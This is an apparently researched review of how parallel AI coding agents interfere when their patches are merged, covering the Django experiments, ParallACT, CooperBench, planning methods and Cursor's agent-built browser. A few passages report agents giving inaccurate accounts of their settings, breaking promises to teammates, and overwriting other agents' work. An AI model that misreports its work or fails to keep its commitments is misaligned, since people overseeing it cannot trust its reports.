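
The third tier used tasks built around 12 real helper functions from Django. A script changed the helper in one of three ways, while GPT-5.5, given only the old version of the code, wrote a new function that had to call it.

| Scripted change to the helper | What happens to a call written for the old version |
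|---|---|
| New name | The old name no longer exists |
| New required argument | The call leaves the argument out |
| New return type | The caller gets an object that contains the text, not the text itself |

One of the helpers, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5 had to write a function that strips spaces and hyphens and then calls the helper. The function passed its tests and merged cleanly with the scripted patch, but the merged program stopped with an error because that patch had renamed the helper to `phone_to_numeric`.

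The 108 runs covered 12 helpers, with three kinds of change to each helper and three attempts at each change. In 105 runs (97%), the new function passed alone, merged cleanly and then failed.

### Why 1 in 834 and 97% are both right

The two results are answers to different questions. For one patch to break another, two things have to happen:

```
chance of interference  =  chance that one patch breaks something the other uses
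                           x  chance that the other patch then fails
```

Every constructed task contains a clash, because the script always breaks the helper that the agent has to call. The 97% is therefore the failure rate among pairs of patches that clash. If one pair of parallel patches in 1,000 clashed this way, a 97% failure rate would mean interference in about 0.1% of all pairs. If one pair in ten did, it would be nearly 10%. The constructed tasks can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

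The pairs of real pull requests could have measured the whole product, but they were filtered, because Django's maintainers had reviewed and accepted both changes. If two changes had clashed, someone would probably have adjusted one before accepting it, and the final version would include the fix.

The pair of pull requests that the researchers linked to `phone2numeric` shows a milder version of the same problem. One changes the arguments of the function `as_sql`, and the other adds a method that calls it. This could have caused a failure, but existing calls still worked because the first change only added to what the function accepted. The constructed task keeps the dependency and replaces the harmless change with a breaking one.

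The choice of cases also matters a lot in earlier studies of human merges. *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018) examined 52 merges from popular Java projects in which both sides had changed the same function. Da Silva and colleagues likewise chose changes to the same part of a Java class. By contrast, *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) collected 100 textual conflicts and 100 compilation conflicts from 35 repositories, but only four cases in which the program built and then misbehaved.

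| Cases | How the researchers chose them | Behavioural conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Django pull requests | Both changes accepted | 1 of 834 runs (0.1%) |
| Merges in nine Java projects | Both sides changed the same function | 11 of 52 (21%) |
| Changes studied by Da Silva and colleagues | Both sides changed the same function or field | 28 of 85 (33%) |
| Constructed Django tasks | One side always breaks what the other calls | 105 of 108 runs (97%) |

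None of these figures measures how often agents' patches pass alone but fail when merged in real use. Measuring that would require records of patches that agents wrote in parallel, saved before anyone reviewed or repaired them. The rate would depend on how a team divides its work, since agents working on unrelated parts of a program are less likely to break each other's changes.

### Telling the agent what changed

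If outdated information causes these failures, up-to-date information should prevent most of them. The researchers repeated the 108 constructed runs with an oracle message, an accurate description of the other agent's finished patch. For the planted rename, for example, the message would tell the agent that `wrap1` is now called `bracket1`. With the message, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) produced merged code that passed.

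All 36 runs with a changed return type succeeded. Runs with required arguments failed more often because the agent sometimes edited the helper itself, which created a textual conflict with the scripted patch. Among the runs that still merged cleanly, 93% passed. Together, the two percentages imply that about 12 of the 19 unsuccessful runs ended in a textual conflict and about seven in a silent failure. A textual conflict is the better outcome because Git reports it.

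This is a best case for communication because the other patch was finished, its description was complete, and the message arrived before the agent wrote its code. Two agents that start at the same time can share only their plans. *CooperBench* (2026) and the ParallACT benchmark in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) study coordination between agents whose work is still in progress.

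### When both patches fix the same fault

Parallel patches can also conflict without changing any interface. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, give the example of a program that fails to apply a discount, which either the pricing code or the checkout code could apply. If one agent adds the discount to the pricing code and another adds it to the checkout code, the merged program applies it twice.

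Their worked version includes a third, unrelated fault in the receipts and gives the program a penalty, where 0 is a perfect score:

```
penalty = 2 * (1 - pricing - checkout)^2 + (1 - receipt)
```

Each name is 1 if that patch is in the program and 0 if it is not.

| Patches applied | Discount | Receipt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Missing | Wrong | 3 |
| Pricing | Once | Wrong | 1 |
| Checkout | Once | Wrong | 1 |
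| Receipt | Missing | Right | 2 |
| All three | Twice | Right | 2 |
| Pricing and receipt | Once | Right | 0 |

Applied separately, the three patches lower the penalty by 2, 2 and 1, but merging them lowers it by only 1 in total. The merged program is still better than the original, so a rule that accepts any improvement would accept it and miss the perfect solution.

Li and colleagues tested this on seven small repair tasks with three modules each. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each task three times and Claude Sonnet 5 once, giving 28 runs. In 11 of them, two patches passed the relevant check separately and failed it together. Here is how often each way of combining patches led to a program that passed every check:

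| Method | Runs with a conflict | Runs without a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Merge everything | 0 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
| Merge everything, but only if fewer checks fail | 1 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
| Merge only patches that share no check | 11 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
| One agent does all the work | 11 of 11 | 17 of 17 |

The simplest method still failed after further rounds of work. In one task, the number of failed checks fell from 21 to 5 and stayed there, because the two agents kept adding or removing the same code at the same time.

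The method that solved every run needs a list of which modules each check depends on. It sorts the modules into groups so that no check depends on two modules in the same group, then applies the patches from the group with the largest total improvement. In the example, pricing and receipt form one group with an improvement of 3, and checkout forms another with 2. With two groups, the better one always accounts for at least half of the total improvement. The method can try the remaining patches again in the next round.

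The method may combine two patches that clash if the list of dependencies is incomplete. In the shop example, someone would have to know that a check on bulk updates also depends on the code for looking up prices. The tasks in this experiment came with their dependencies already listed, but real programs rarely have a complete list.

Splitting the work was also unnecessary on tasks this small. The single agent succeeded in all 28 runs, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 its input cost was about a quarter of the successful merging method's.

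### Two agents writing one class

In the Django tasks, each agent could read the same existing code, but agents that write new code together have to agree on things that don't exist yet. An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 tested this on 51 Python classes. A class groups data with the functions that use it, so functions written by different agents must store and read the data in the same way.

Two agents each wrote some of the functions of a class. The researchers gave them opposite habits: the instructions told one agent to store collections as lists, and the other to store them as dictionaries, which find an entry by a key such as a name. They also varied the specification over four levels, from full descriptions with examples down to function names and arguments. In a comparison run, one agent wrote the whole class. The figures are the average share of tests passed:

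| Detail in the specification | One agent | Two agents | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| Somewhat less | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| Little | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
| Names and arguments only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.2 |

In one example, two agents each wrote half of a class that manages students' grades. One agent stored the students in a list and added to it with an operation that only lists have, but the other agent's functions expected dictionaries. When the researchers simply joined the two halves, all 31 tests failed, while the code from a single agent with the full description passed 30.

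Most of the two agents' fall from 58.2% to 24.6% seems to come from the task getting harder when nobody explains what the functions should do, rather than from worse coordination. The single agent's score fell by 32.8 points, almost as much as the two agents' 33.6. The effect of splitting the work is the gap between the columns, which is large even with a full specification and hardly changes with a vaguer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar gap, between about 26 and 39 points.

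Part of this gap comes from an unfair comparison. The single agent could see the class's constructor, the function that sets up its data, and so knew whether the students were in a list or a dictionary. The two agents could not. The researchers therefore ran all four combinations on 50 of the tasks, averaging over the four levels of detail:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
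| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowers the score by 11 to 15 points, and splitting the work lowers it by 16 to 20. So about half of the original gap remains when both sides have the same information.

Even this remainder probably overstates the problem for ordinary agents. Only the paired agents had instructions to prefer lists or dictionaries, and those instructions were chosen to clash. Without them, two copies of the same model might well make the same choice. Unlike the interference count, the experiment also doesn't check that each half works alone, because half a class can't pass the tests for the whole.

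The researchers then had another agent merge the two halves into one class. For some merges, a program first compared the code of the two halves, and the agent received a list of the places where they used different data structures.

| Specification given to the merging agent | No list of conflicts | With list of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Names and arguments only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full descriptions and examples | 88.9% | 82.3% |

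The list of conflicts did not help, while the full specification raised the result to the level of a single agent. However, the merging agent could rewrite the code, and at both levels of detail it scored about as well as one agent writing the class from the same specification. The gain may come more from having one agent make all the decisions again than from repairing a merge.

The program that looked for conflicts was still useful as a warning. With the least detailed specification, it flagged 30 classes, 29 of which later failed most of their tests. It missed another 14 that also failed. It can detect when one agent used a list and the other a dictionary, but not when both used dictionaries with different keys.

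Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, object that comparing the code after both agents finish is too late, because each has already built on its own assumptions. In their system, agents declare the interfaces of their modules early, and a program checks each submission against the declaration without running the code. If an agent revises an interface, the agents that depend on it must read the new version before they can finish. This should catch a renamed helper or a missing argument, but not the price cache fault, where every function keeps its name, arguments and return type. To find that fault, a test must look up a price, run the bulk update on the merged code and look up the price again.

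## Experiments on awareness, messages and work order between agents

In the Django tasks of *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026), an accurate message about the other agent's finished patch prevented most failures. Agents that start at the same time have no finished patch to describe, so they have to guess each other's plans, exchange messages or take turns. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* uses its ParallACT benchmark to compare these arrangements on 155 pairs of tasks from 11 open-source projects. A pair counts as solved if one program satisfies both requests.

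### How ParallACT pairs its tasks

Each pair starts from a SWE-bench Pro task, which becomes agent A's request. The researchers added a separate request for agent B that involves the same code. They wrote 27 of the pairs by hand, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the other 128, and checked every pair themselves. Normally, each agent sees only its own request and none of the tests.

In the 70 complementary pairs, the two patches must share an interface. In the 85 contradictory pairs, the two requests require different changes to the same code. The name "contradictory" is slightly misleading, since a single program can always satisfy both requests.

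A pair would be useless if an agent could succeed by doing only half the work, or if contradictory patches worked as soon as someone merged them. The researchers therefore ran tests on several versions of each program and kept the pair only if it gave these results:

| Version of the program | Contradictory pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fails both agents' tests | No check |
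| One reference patch | Passes that agent's tests | Fails the integration test |
| Both reference patches, applied in turn or merged by Git | Fails the combined tests | Passes the integration test |
| A joint solution written for both requests | Passes the combined tests | No check |

One contradictory pair comes from Ansible, the server-management tool. Its function `isidentifier` checks whether a string is a valid variable name. Agent A must make it reject names with non-English letters, such as "křížek". Agent B must add an optional setting, `allow_dotted`, that lets the function accept names joined by dots.

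| Name to check | Patch A alone | Patch B alone | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `křížek` | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| `foo.bar`, with `allow_dotted` on | No such setting | Accepted | Accepted |

Patch A replaces the body of the function, while patch B keeps the old body and adds to it. Both edit the same lines, so Git reports a conflict. The short joint solution keeps B's new setting and applies A's rules to each part of the name. Claude Opus 4.8 found a working solution when one agent had both requests and in every run where two agents took turns. Two agents working in parallel never found one, even with messages.

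A complementary pair comes from Vuls, a program that looks up devices in databases of known security holes. Vuls first converts what a device reports about itself into standard names. Agent A must make it produce a hardware name for FortiSwitch devices, and agent B must make it choose the software names based on the hardware name. With only patch A, the program still gives the firmware a name meant for other devices. If patch B is applied alone, there is no FortiSwitch hardware name to read, so the program produces no software names at all.

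The two reference patches merge cleanly and work together. But when Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on the requests in parallel, agent B did not know that another agent was producing the hardware name and wrote its own code for it. The agents' edits overlapped, and keeping both would have listed the hardware twice. Telling each agent that another was working on a related request was enough to solve this pair.

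### One agent, two in turn, or two at once

The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 85 of the pairs (50 contradictory and 35 complementary). They also ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on all 155 pairs in both Claude Code and Codex. These models were Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, and the table gives the average of the six combinations of model and tool. The last column is a weighted count of the tokens (pieces of text) that Claude Opus 4.8 read and wrote on contradictory pairs, scaled so that the count for one agent is 1.

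| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% | 1.00 |
| Agent A, then agent B | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% | 1.18 |
| Two turns each | 50% | 80% | 52% | 70% | 1.88 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% | 1.17 |
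| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% | 1.42 |
| Parallel, with messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% | 1.63 |
| Parallel, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% | 2.74 |

The Opus and open-model columns cover different sets of pairs, so comparing them doesn't show which models are better. On the 50 contradictory pairs that all of them attempted, the open models averaged 72% with one agent and 22% with two unaware agents.

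Taking turns recovered most of the loss, and on contradictory pairs it used almost the same number of tokens as unaware parallel work. But agent B has to wait for agent A, which becomes impractical with hundreds of agents. Giving each agent a second turn used more tokens without clearly helping.

The individual patches were not the main problem. From the published results for each agent on contradictory pairs, it is possible to calculate how often both of Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed their own tests before merging:

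```
patch A passes its own tests                  68%
patch B passes its own tests                  92%
at least one of them passes                   98%
both pass                  68 + 92 - 98   =   62%
the merged program passes both sets           16%
```

The unaware agents therefore did as well as a single agent until someone merged their work. In another version of the experiment, each agent could run its own hidden tests while working. Both patches passed when tested separately in 98% of the pairs, but the merged program passed in only 38%. A single agent with both requests and both sets of tests succeeded in 98%. Running the tests improved each patch but did not ensure that the two worked together.

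Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. Across the parallel arrangements, both of Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed alone in 58% of the contradictory failures, and Git reported a conflict in nearly all of those cases. In 53% of the complementary failures, the patches merged cleanly, but the two halves used different names, arguments or forms of data. A team without an integration test might not notice these mismatches.

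### The choice of merge method

Two agents working in turn edit one copy of the program, but parallel patches have to be merged. The researchers tried three methods: applying both sets of edits directly, using Git, and having a small model resolve any conflicts. They counted a pair as solved if any of the three results passed. Here are the separate rates for unaware agents:

| | Direct | Git | Small model | Any of the three |
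|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, contradictory | 10% | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| Opus 4.8, complementary | 51% | 54% | 54% | 57% |
| Open models, contradictory | 7% | 9% | 19% | 19% |
| Open models, complementary | 41% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

The published parallel rates are therefore higher than a team relying on Git alone would achieve. With the open models, such a team would have solved only 9% of the contradictory pairs, less than half the reported rate. Even with the small model's help, the open models stayed far below the 60% they reached by taking turns.

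### When the second agent undoes the first one's work

When agents take turns, the second agent can see the first agent's code but not the request behind it, and it can break existing behaviour by deleting that code. In 23% of handovers on contradictory pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 removed at least half of the lines the previous agent added, compared with 5% on complementary pairs. In runs where this happened, the first agent's request passed 37% of the time, compared with 73% in other runs.

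Access to the edit history raised the share of handovers with such an overwrite from 15% to 30%, although the researchers had expected it to help agents preserve each other's work. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at the request they had been given. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. In BOBA-Bench, too, an agent that found its own earlier commit in the project's history decided there was nothing to preserve.

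### Awareness and messages

Telling agents that another agent was working on a related request made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8's success on contradictory pairs rose from 16% to 26%, but with only 50 pairs, this could easily be chance. The open models did not improve on contradictory pairs, but gained about 5 points on complementary pairs.

Messages did help the open models, raising success by 5 to 8 points over awareness alone while using 15% to 55% more tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 did best when each agent had a separate inbox and had to exchange plans at set stages, with 32% success on contradictory pairs and 77% on complementary ones. On contradictory pairs, this setup used 2.23 times as many tokens as a single agent, which succeeded almost twice as often.

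Most of the messages were relevant, but agents often read them too late. Agents had to run a command to see new messages, and they mainly did so at the beginning and end of their work.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that the other agent ever read | 67% | 68% |
| Messages it read before its first edit | 21% | 23% |
| Messages that arrived after it had finished | 29% | 27% |
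| Conversations that reached a concrete agreement | 59% | 74% |

An agreement did not guarantee compatible code. On contradictory pairs, 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those passed. Some agents agreed on a design and then both wrote it, and small differences in variable names or line order caused Git to report a conflict. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

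When each agent also received the other's full request, conflicts on contradictory pairs fell from about two-thirds of runs to fewer than one in five, and success reached 56%. In 85% of the conversations, the agents decided who would edit the shared code. Those runs passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In about 15%, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew.

The researchers describe this as a test of whether agents lack information or fail to use the channel, but the instructions also added that someone would merge the patches and that both requests had to be satisfied afterwards. Agents could also wait up to 90 seconds for a reply. Some of the gain may come from these changes, which would be much easier to adopt than sharing every request with every agent.

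### Teammates in CooperBench

*CooperBench* gave agents some of that information from the start. Its instructions said that another agent was working on a separate branch, that the branches would be merged, and that the agents must prevent conflicts. New messages appeared automatically in an agent's next step. The benchmark has 652 pairs of features from 12 libraries, and every pair has a joint solution.

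The researchers merged patches with Git, then by keeping both sides of any conflict, then with a small model, and moved to the next method only if the tests had not passed. These are the success rates for the models of 2025 that they tested:

| Model | One agent | Git only, no messages | Git only, messages | All methods, no messages | All methods, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
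| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6.3% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the loss from working in pairs as 30%, while its introduction gives about 50% for the leading models. The relative loss calculated from the counts for all five models together is 46%.

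The paper's conclusion that messages don't improve success holds when all three merge methods are available, but with Git alone, messages raised GPT-5's success by 6.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 4.4. Messages mostly helped agents avoid editing the same lines, and those conflicts could often be repaired anyway by keeping both sides.

In one case from Jinja, a library for filling in text templates, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" belong to the same group, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines to edit. Both tried to avoid a conflict over the function's list of options, but they never confirmed what the first option's default should be. One agent correctly set it to ignore capitalization, the other reported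 the opposite setting, and the pair failed.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, one agent had explained its plan but the other didn't take the plan into account. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for instance because nobody answered a question. These failures occurred even though CooperBench delivered messages automatically, so delivering messages promptly would probably not have been enough to solve ParallACT's problems.

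In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each agent added another feature that had to work. If each feature had an 83% chance of working, two would both work 69% of the time, and four would all work 47% of the time. The measured rate for four agents is well below that, so coordination probably did get harder, but 46 tasks from three sets are not much evidence.

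### Planning the order in advance

A different approach is to decide who may edit what, and in which order to merge, before anyone starts. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tests it with a benchmark called NP-Bench. The planner receives a list of the files that each task will change and the interfaces it relies on. It then works as follows:

1. It puts tasks that would change the same file into different groups, so that agents working at the same time never share a file.
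2. If one task changes an interface that another relies on, it schedules the change to merge first.
3. It tells each agent which files it may edit and, where relevant, what the new interface will look like.

Muku compared this plan with no coordination and with a system that warned agents after it had detected an edit:

| | Scripted scenarios with a working merge | Live runs with Claude Opus 4.8 |
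|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 1 of 9 | 0 of 15 |
| Warning after an edit | 4 of 9 | 0 of 15 |
| Plan in advance | 9 of 9 | 15 of 15 |

The scripted scenarios used simulated agents, with no model writing code. An agent made the right edit if the plan had reassigned its work or a warning had reached it in time, and the wrong edit otherwise. Warnings worked as well as the plan when tasks ran one after another, but came too late when tasks ran at the same time. These scenarios check that the planner works as designed, and the perfect score follows almost directly from the rules of the simulation.

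The live runs in the table all used one invented problem. One agent changed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, while another wrote code that added up invoices. The warning told the second agent only that a teammate might be editing something, but the plan gave it the exact new field. The plan differed from the warning in both timing and detail, so a late but detailed warning might also have worked. Muku acknowledges this and the fact that a person supplied the lists of files and interfaces. Producing those lists automatically for a real program may be the hardest part. Muku also built both the planner and the benchmark.

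In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), a managing agent plans the order of work. It reads the program, maps which parts depend on which, and assigns a part only after everything it depends on has been merged. Each worker edits a separate copy, runs the relevant tests and resolves any conflict its patch causes. When building Python libraries from an outline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.1 with this method, compared with 53.1 as a single agent, but the method cost about four times as much and took more than twice as long.

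The paper's abstract reports only the largest gains among three models, 14.7 points on that benchmark and 25.6 on another. The other models gained 3.6 to 7.4 points. Still, the results show that several agents can outperform one on a large job if one agent plans all of it and the others test their work before merging. ParallACT deliberately excludes such a planner, because its two requests come from people who may not know about each other.

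Some systems let agents reserve work without a manager. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that a shared record of claimed tasks cut duplicated work from 78% to zero. *AgentRoom* (2026), in which agents claim files and announce their plans, found no behavioural conflicts in its main set of runs. Claiming a file would stop both agents from rewriting `isidentifier`, but would not by itself ensure that two files have compatible interfaces.

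### How often agents would face such tasks

ParallACT states that it measures how agents handle conflicts, not how often conflicts arise. The contradictory family is especially severe because its pairs were selected so that the two reference patches fail when merged. If both unaware agents reproduced the reference patches exactly, applying both sets of edits or merging them with Git would always fail, and only the small model could still produce a working program. The 16% is therefore less surprising than the small effect of messages. Complementary pairs are a fairer test of parallel work because their reference patches do work together. On those pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 29 points instead of 46.

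The loss can be smaller still on less carefully selected tasks. In WideSWE, separate runs for each repository solved almost as many tasks as joint runs. But each separate run received the full request, so it had information that ParallACT's unaware agents lacked.

Developers also try to avoid tasks like ParallACT's. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 developers said they divided work so that their agents would not touch each other's output. One misjudged the division and spent more time reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks in sequence. But developers can separate only the tasks they know about, and two people who each send an agent to the same project may never compare plans.

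Earlier research cited in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 79.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's. Many of these overlapping pull requests probably involve unrelated code. The paper itself merged 716 pairs of pull requests and found textual conflicts in 167 (23%), but it deliberately included extra pairs by different agents, so that percentage does not apply to agent pull requests in general.

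## Agent teams that build whole programs

ParallACT's two requests came from people who might not know about each other, so nobody planned the work as a whole. Other systems give a team of agents a single request for an entire program, and the team has to divide the work. MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, divided it by giving agents the job titles of a software company.

In MetaGPT, agents mostly pass each other documents. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect lists the files and the interfaces between them, a project manager turns the list into tasks, an engineer writes the code, and another agent tests it. ChatDev relies more on conversations between two agents at a time. For example, a programmer and a reviewer discuss the code, and then the programmer and a tester discuss what went wrong when it ran.

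### How an interface gets lost between roles

Each agent knows the program mainly through what earlier agents wrote, so if one leaves out part of an interface, the next has to guess it. Suppose someone asks for a quiz game that announces a champion:

| Role | What it produces | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | "`top_scores` returns the ten best scores" | The design omits the order |
| First programmer | A function that returns the scores lowest first | Nobody adds this to the design |
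| Second programmer | A screen that announces the first player on the list as champion | The code assumes highest first |
| Tester | A test that expects ten scores, lowest first | The test copies the first programmer's choice and ignores the screen |

A game can pass every test and still announce the tenth-best player as champion. A separate testing agent helps only if it checks the program against the original request, because expected results taken from the code repeat the code's mistakes.

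In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) read transcripts from several frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and sorted the failures into 14 types. In the three types that concern verification, the team stops too early, checks too little or checks the wrong thing. ChatDev, for example, wrote a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but didn't check it against the rules of chess.

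### Seven frameworks and 1,200 small programs

Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, compared seven frameworks on 1,200 short descriptions of programs, such as games and educational tools. Every framework used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and could take at most 100 steps per task. The researchers scored the results with ChatDev's own script, which uses these measures:

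- **Completeness** is the share of programs with no placeholder code left in them.
- **Executability** is the share of programs that run.
- **Consistency** is the similarity between the code and the task description, after a model has turned both into lists of numbers.
- **Quality** is the product of the other three.

AgentOrchestra and OWL are the only multi-agent systems among the seven. SE-Agent makes three attempts at each task, and the table gives its first.

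| Framework | Agents | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrchestra | Several | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| OWL | Several | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| OpenHands | One | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| SE-Agent | One | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| GPTswarm | One | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Trae | One | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| SWE-agent | One | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

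Yin and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems write more complete programs, but that single agents' programs run more often and are slightly more consistent. The averages support this, though two multi-agent systems are a very small sample. Of the two, only AgentOrchestra stands out for completeness, since OWL scored below two of the single agents. The difference in consistency is about 0.01, which is too small to mean much.

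The gap in executability is larger, with 0.63 for the multi-agent systems and 0.88 for the single agents. But this gap depends on which of SE-Agent's attempts is counted. Its programs were slightly more complete by the third attempt (0.76), but only 26% of them ran. Counting the third attempt instead of the first lowers the single agents' average executability to 0.75.

The researchers attribute the gap partly to planning agents that receive too much information and partly to agents that miss each other's mistakes. This is plausible, but the frameworks also differ in their tools, and the study did not vary the number of agents within any one framework. Tools clearly mattered when the frameworks had to repair existing programs. AgentOrchestra solved 3% of 300 SWE-bench tasks and OWL 10%, while four of the five single agents solved about half. The fifth, GPTswarm, solved 5%. The three weakest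 frameworks all lacked a tool for writing patches in the required format.

None of the measures shows whether the parts of a program work together. The quiz game would count as complete and executable even if it displayed the wrong champion. The study also doesn't test the division of labour in MetaGPT and ChatDev, because AgentOrchestra has a planner and agents for research, analysis and web browsing, but no designer, programmer or tester.

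### Case reports from larger projects

Three accounts from 2026 describe much larger programs. Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor, had agents build a web browser called FastRender. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had them write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Jarred Sumner had them translate Bun, his system for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

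| | Browser | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January | February | July |
| Agents at once | Hundreds, about 2,000 at the peak | 16 | 64 |
| Division of work | Planner agents assigned tasks | Agents claimed tasks | File by file, in scripted loops |
| Main checks on the whole program | The Rust compiler and screenshots | Compiler test suites, real programs and comparison with GCC | The existing test suite |
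| Approximate cost | Several million dollars, by an outside estimate | $20,000 | $165,000 |

All three authors work for companies that sell coding agents (Anthropic bought Bun in 2025), and companies are more likely to publish projects that went well, so the accounts can't show how often agent teams succeed. They also can't show that a change in procedure caused an improvement, because none of the projects had a control, such as the same job done by one agent or with weaker tests. They can show that a team produced a certain program at least once and that certain failures happen in practice. The code is public, so outsiders can check some of the claims.

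### Cursor's browser and the commits that did not build

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a failed first attempt in which agents of equal rank claimed work through a shared file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks, and none took responsibility for making the whole program work.

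In the final design, a planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to other planners. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and sends back a report with any concerns. Workers don't know about the larger system or talk to each other. During a week-long run, the agents wrote over a million lines of code.

The team removed two possible safeguards because they slowed the work. One was an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts before work entered the codebase. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck. The other was a rule that every commit had to be fully correct. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that under this rule a single typo or changed interface could stop the entire system, because many agents would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. He therefore let agents submit work with small errors and relied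 on other agents to fix them soon afterwards.

Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, but gives no figures. The system made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak, so even an error in one commit out of 100 would have added ten errors an hour. The shared code might then rarely have been free of errors, even with quick repairs.

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes reports trying to build the browser two days after Cursor's announcement. The build stopped with 34 errors. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly, and the team had merged recent pull requests even though their automatic checks were failing. This shows that Cursor published the code without a final repair, but it does not prove that the browser had never worked, because 100 commits take only about six minutes at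 the peak rate.

Lin says that hundreds of workers had few merge conflicts. This is consistent with the failed build, because code that merges cleanly may still not compile. Nobody can test the whole program until someone repairs the build.

The repair came quickly, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, built and ran the browser on 19 January, after Cursor had added instructions. He reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that pages were legible and mostly looked right, but Google's search button had a huge plus sign near it and his own site showed one closing quotation mark several times.

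Errors like these are hard for a compiler to find. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Lin, describes some other checks. The agents had the official web standards in the project folder, and they compared screenshots of pages with a reference image. These comparisons test many parts of the browser together, but only on the pages someone chose.

The interview also shows how agents worked around unfinished interfaces. One agent needed the JavaScript engine (the part that runs programs inside web pages) that other agents were still writing, so it added an existing engine, QuickJS, as a temporary substitute. Another agent switched JavaScript off. Both decisions let work continue but delayed testing whether the new engine worked with the rest of the browser.

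The agents' code may also be hard to change safely. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. The code scored 2.1 for architecture because its parts depend heavily on each other, so changes are more likely to cause side effects. The company sells the tool that produced these scores, and it examined only the code's structure, without testing the browser.

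Lin later suggested keeping a separate version of the code, which an agent would regularly repair before release. In another run, the team told the agents to split the program into many self-contained packages. This left the code badly broken, but it was working again within a few days. Each change then compiled faster, so the agents did several times as much work.

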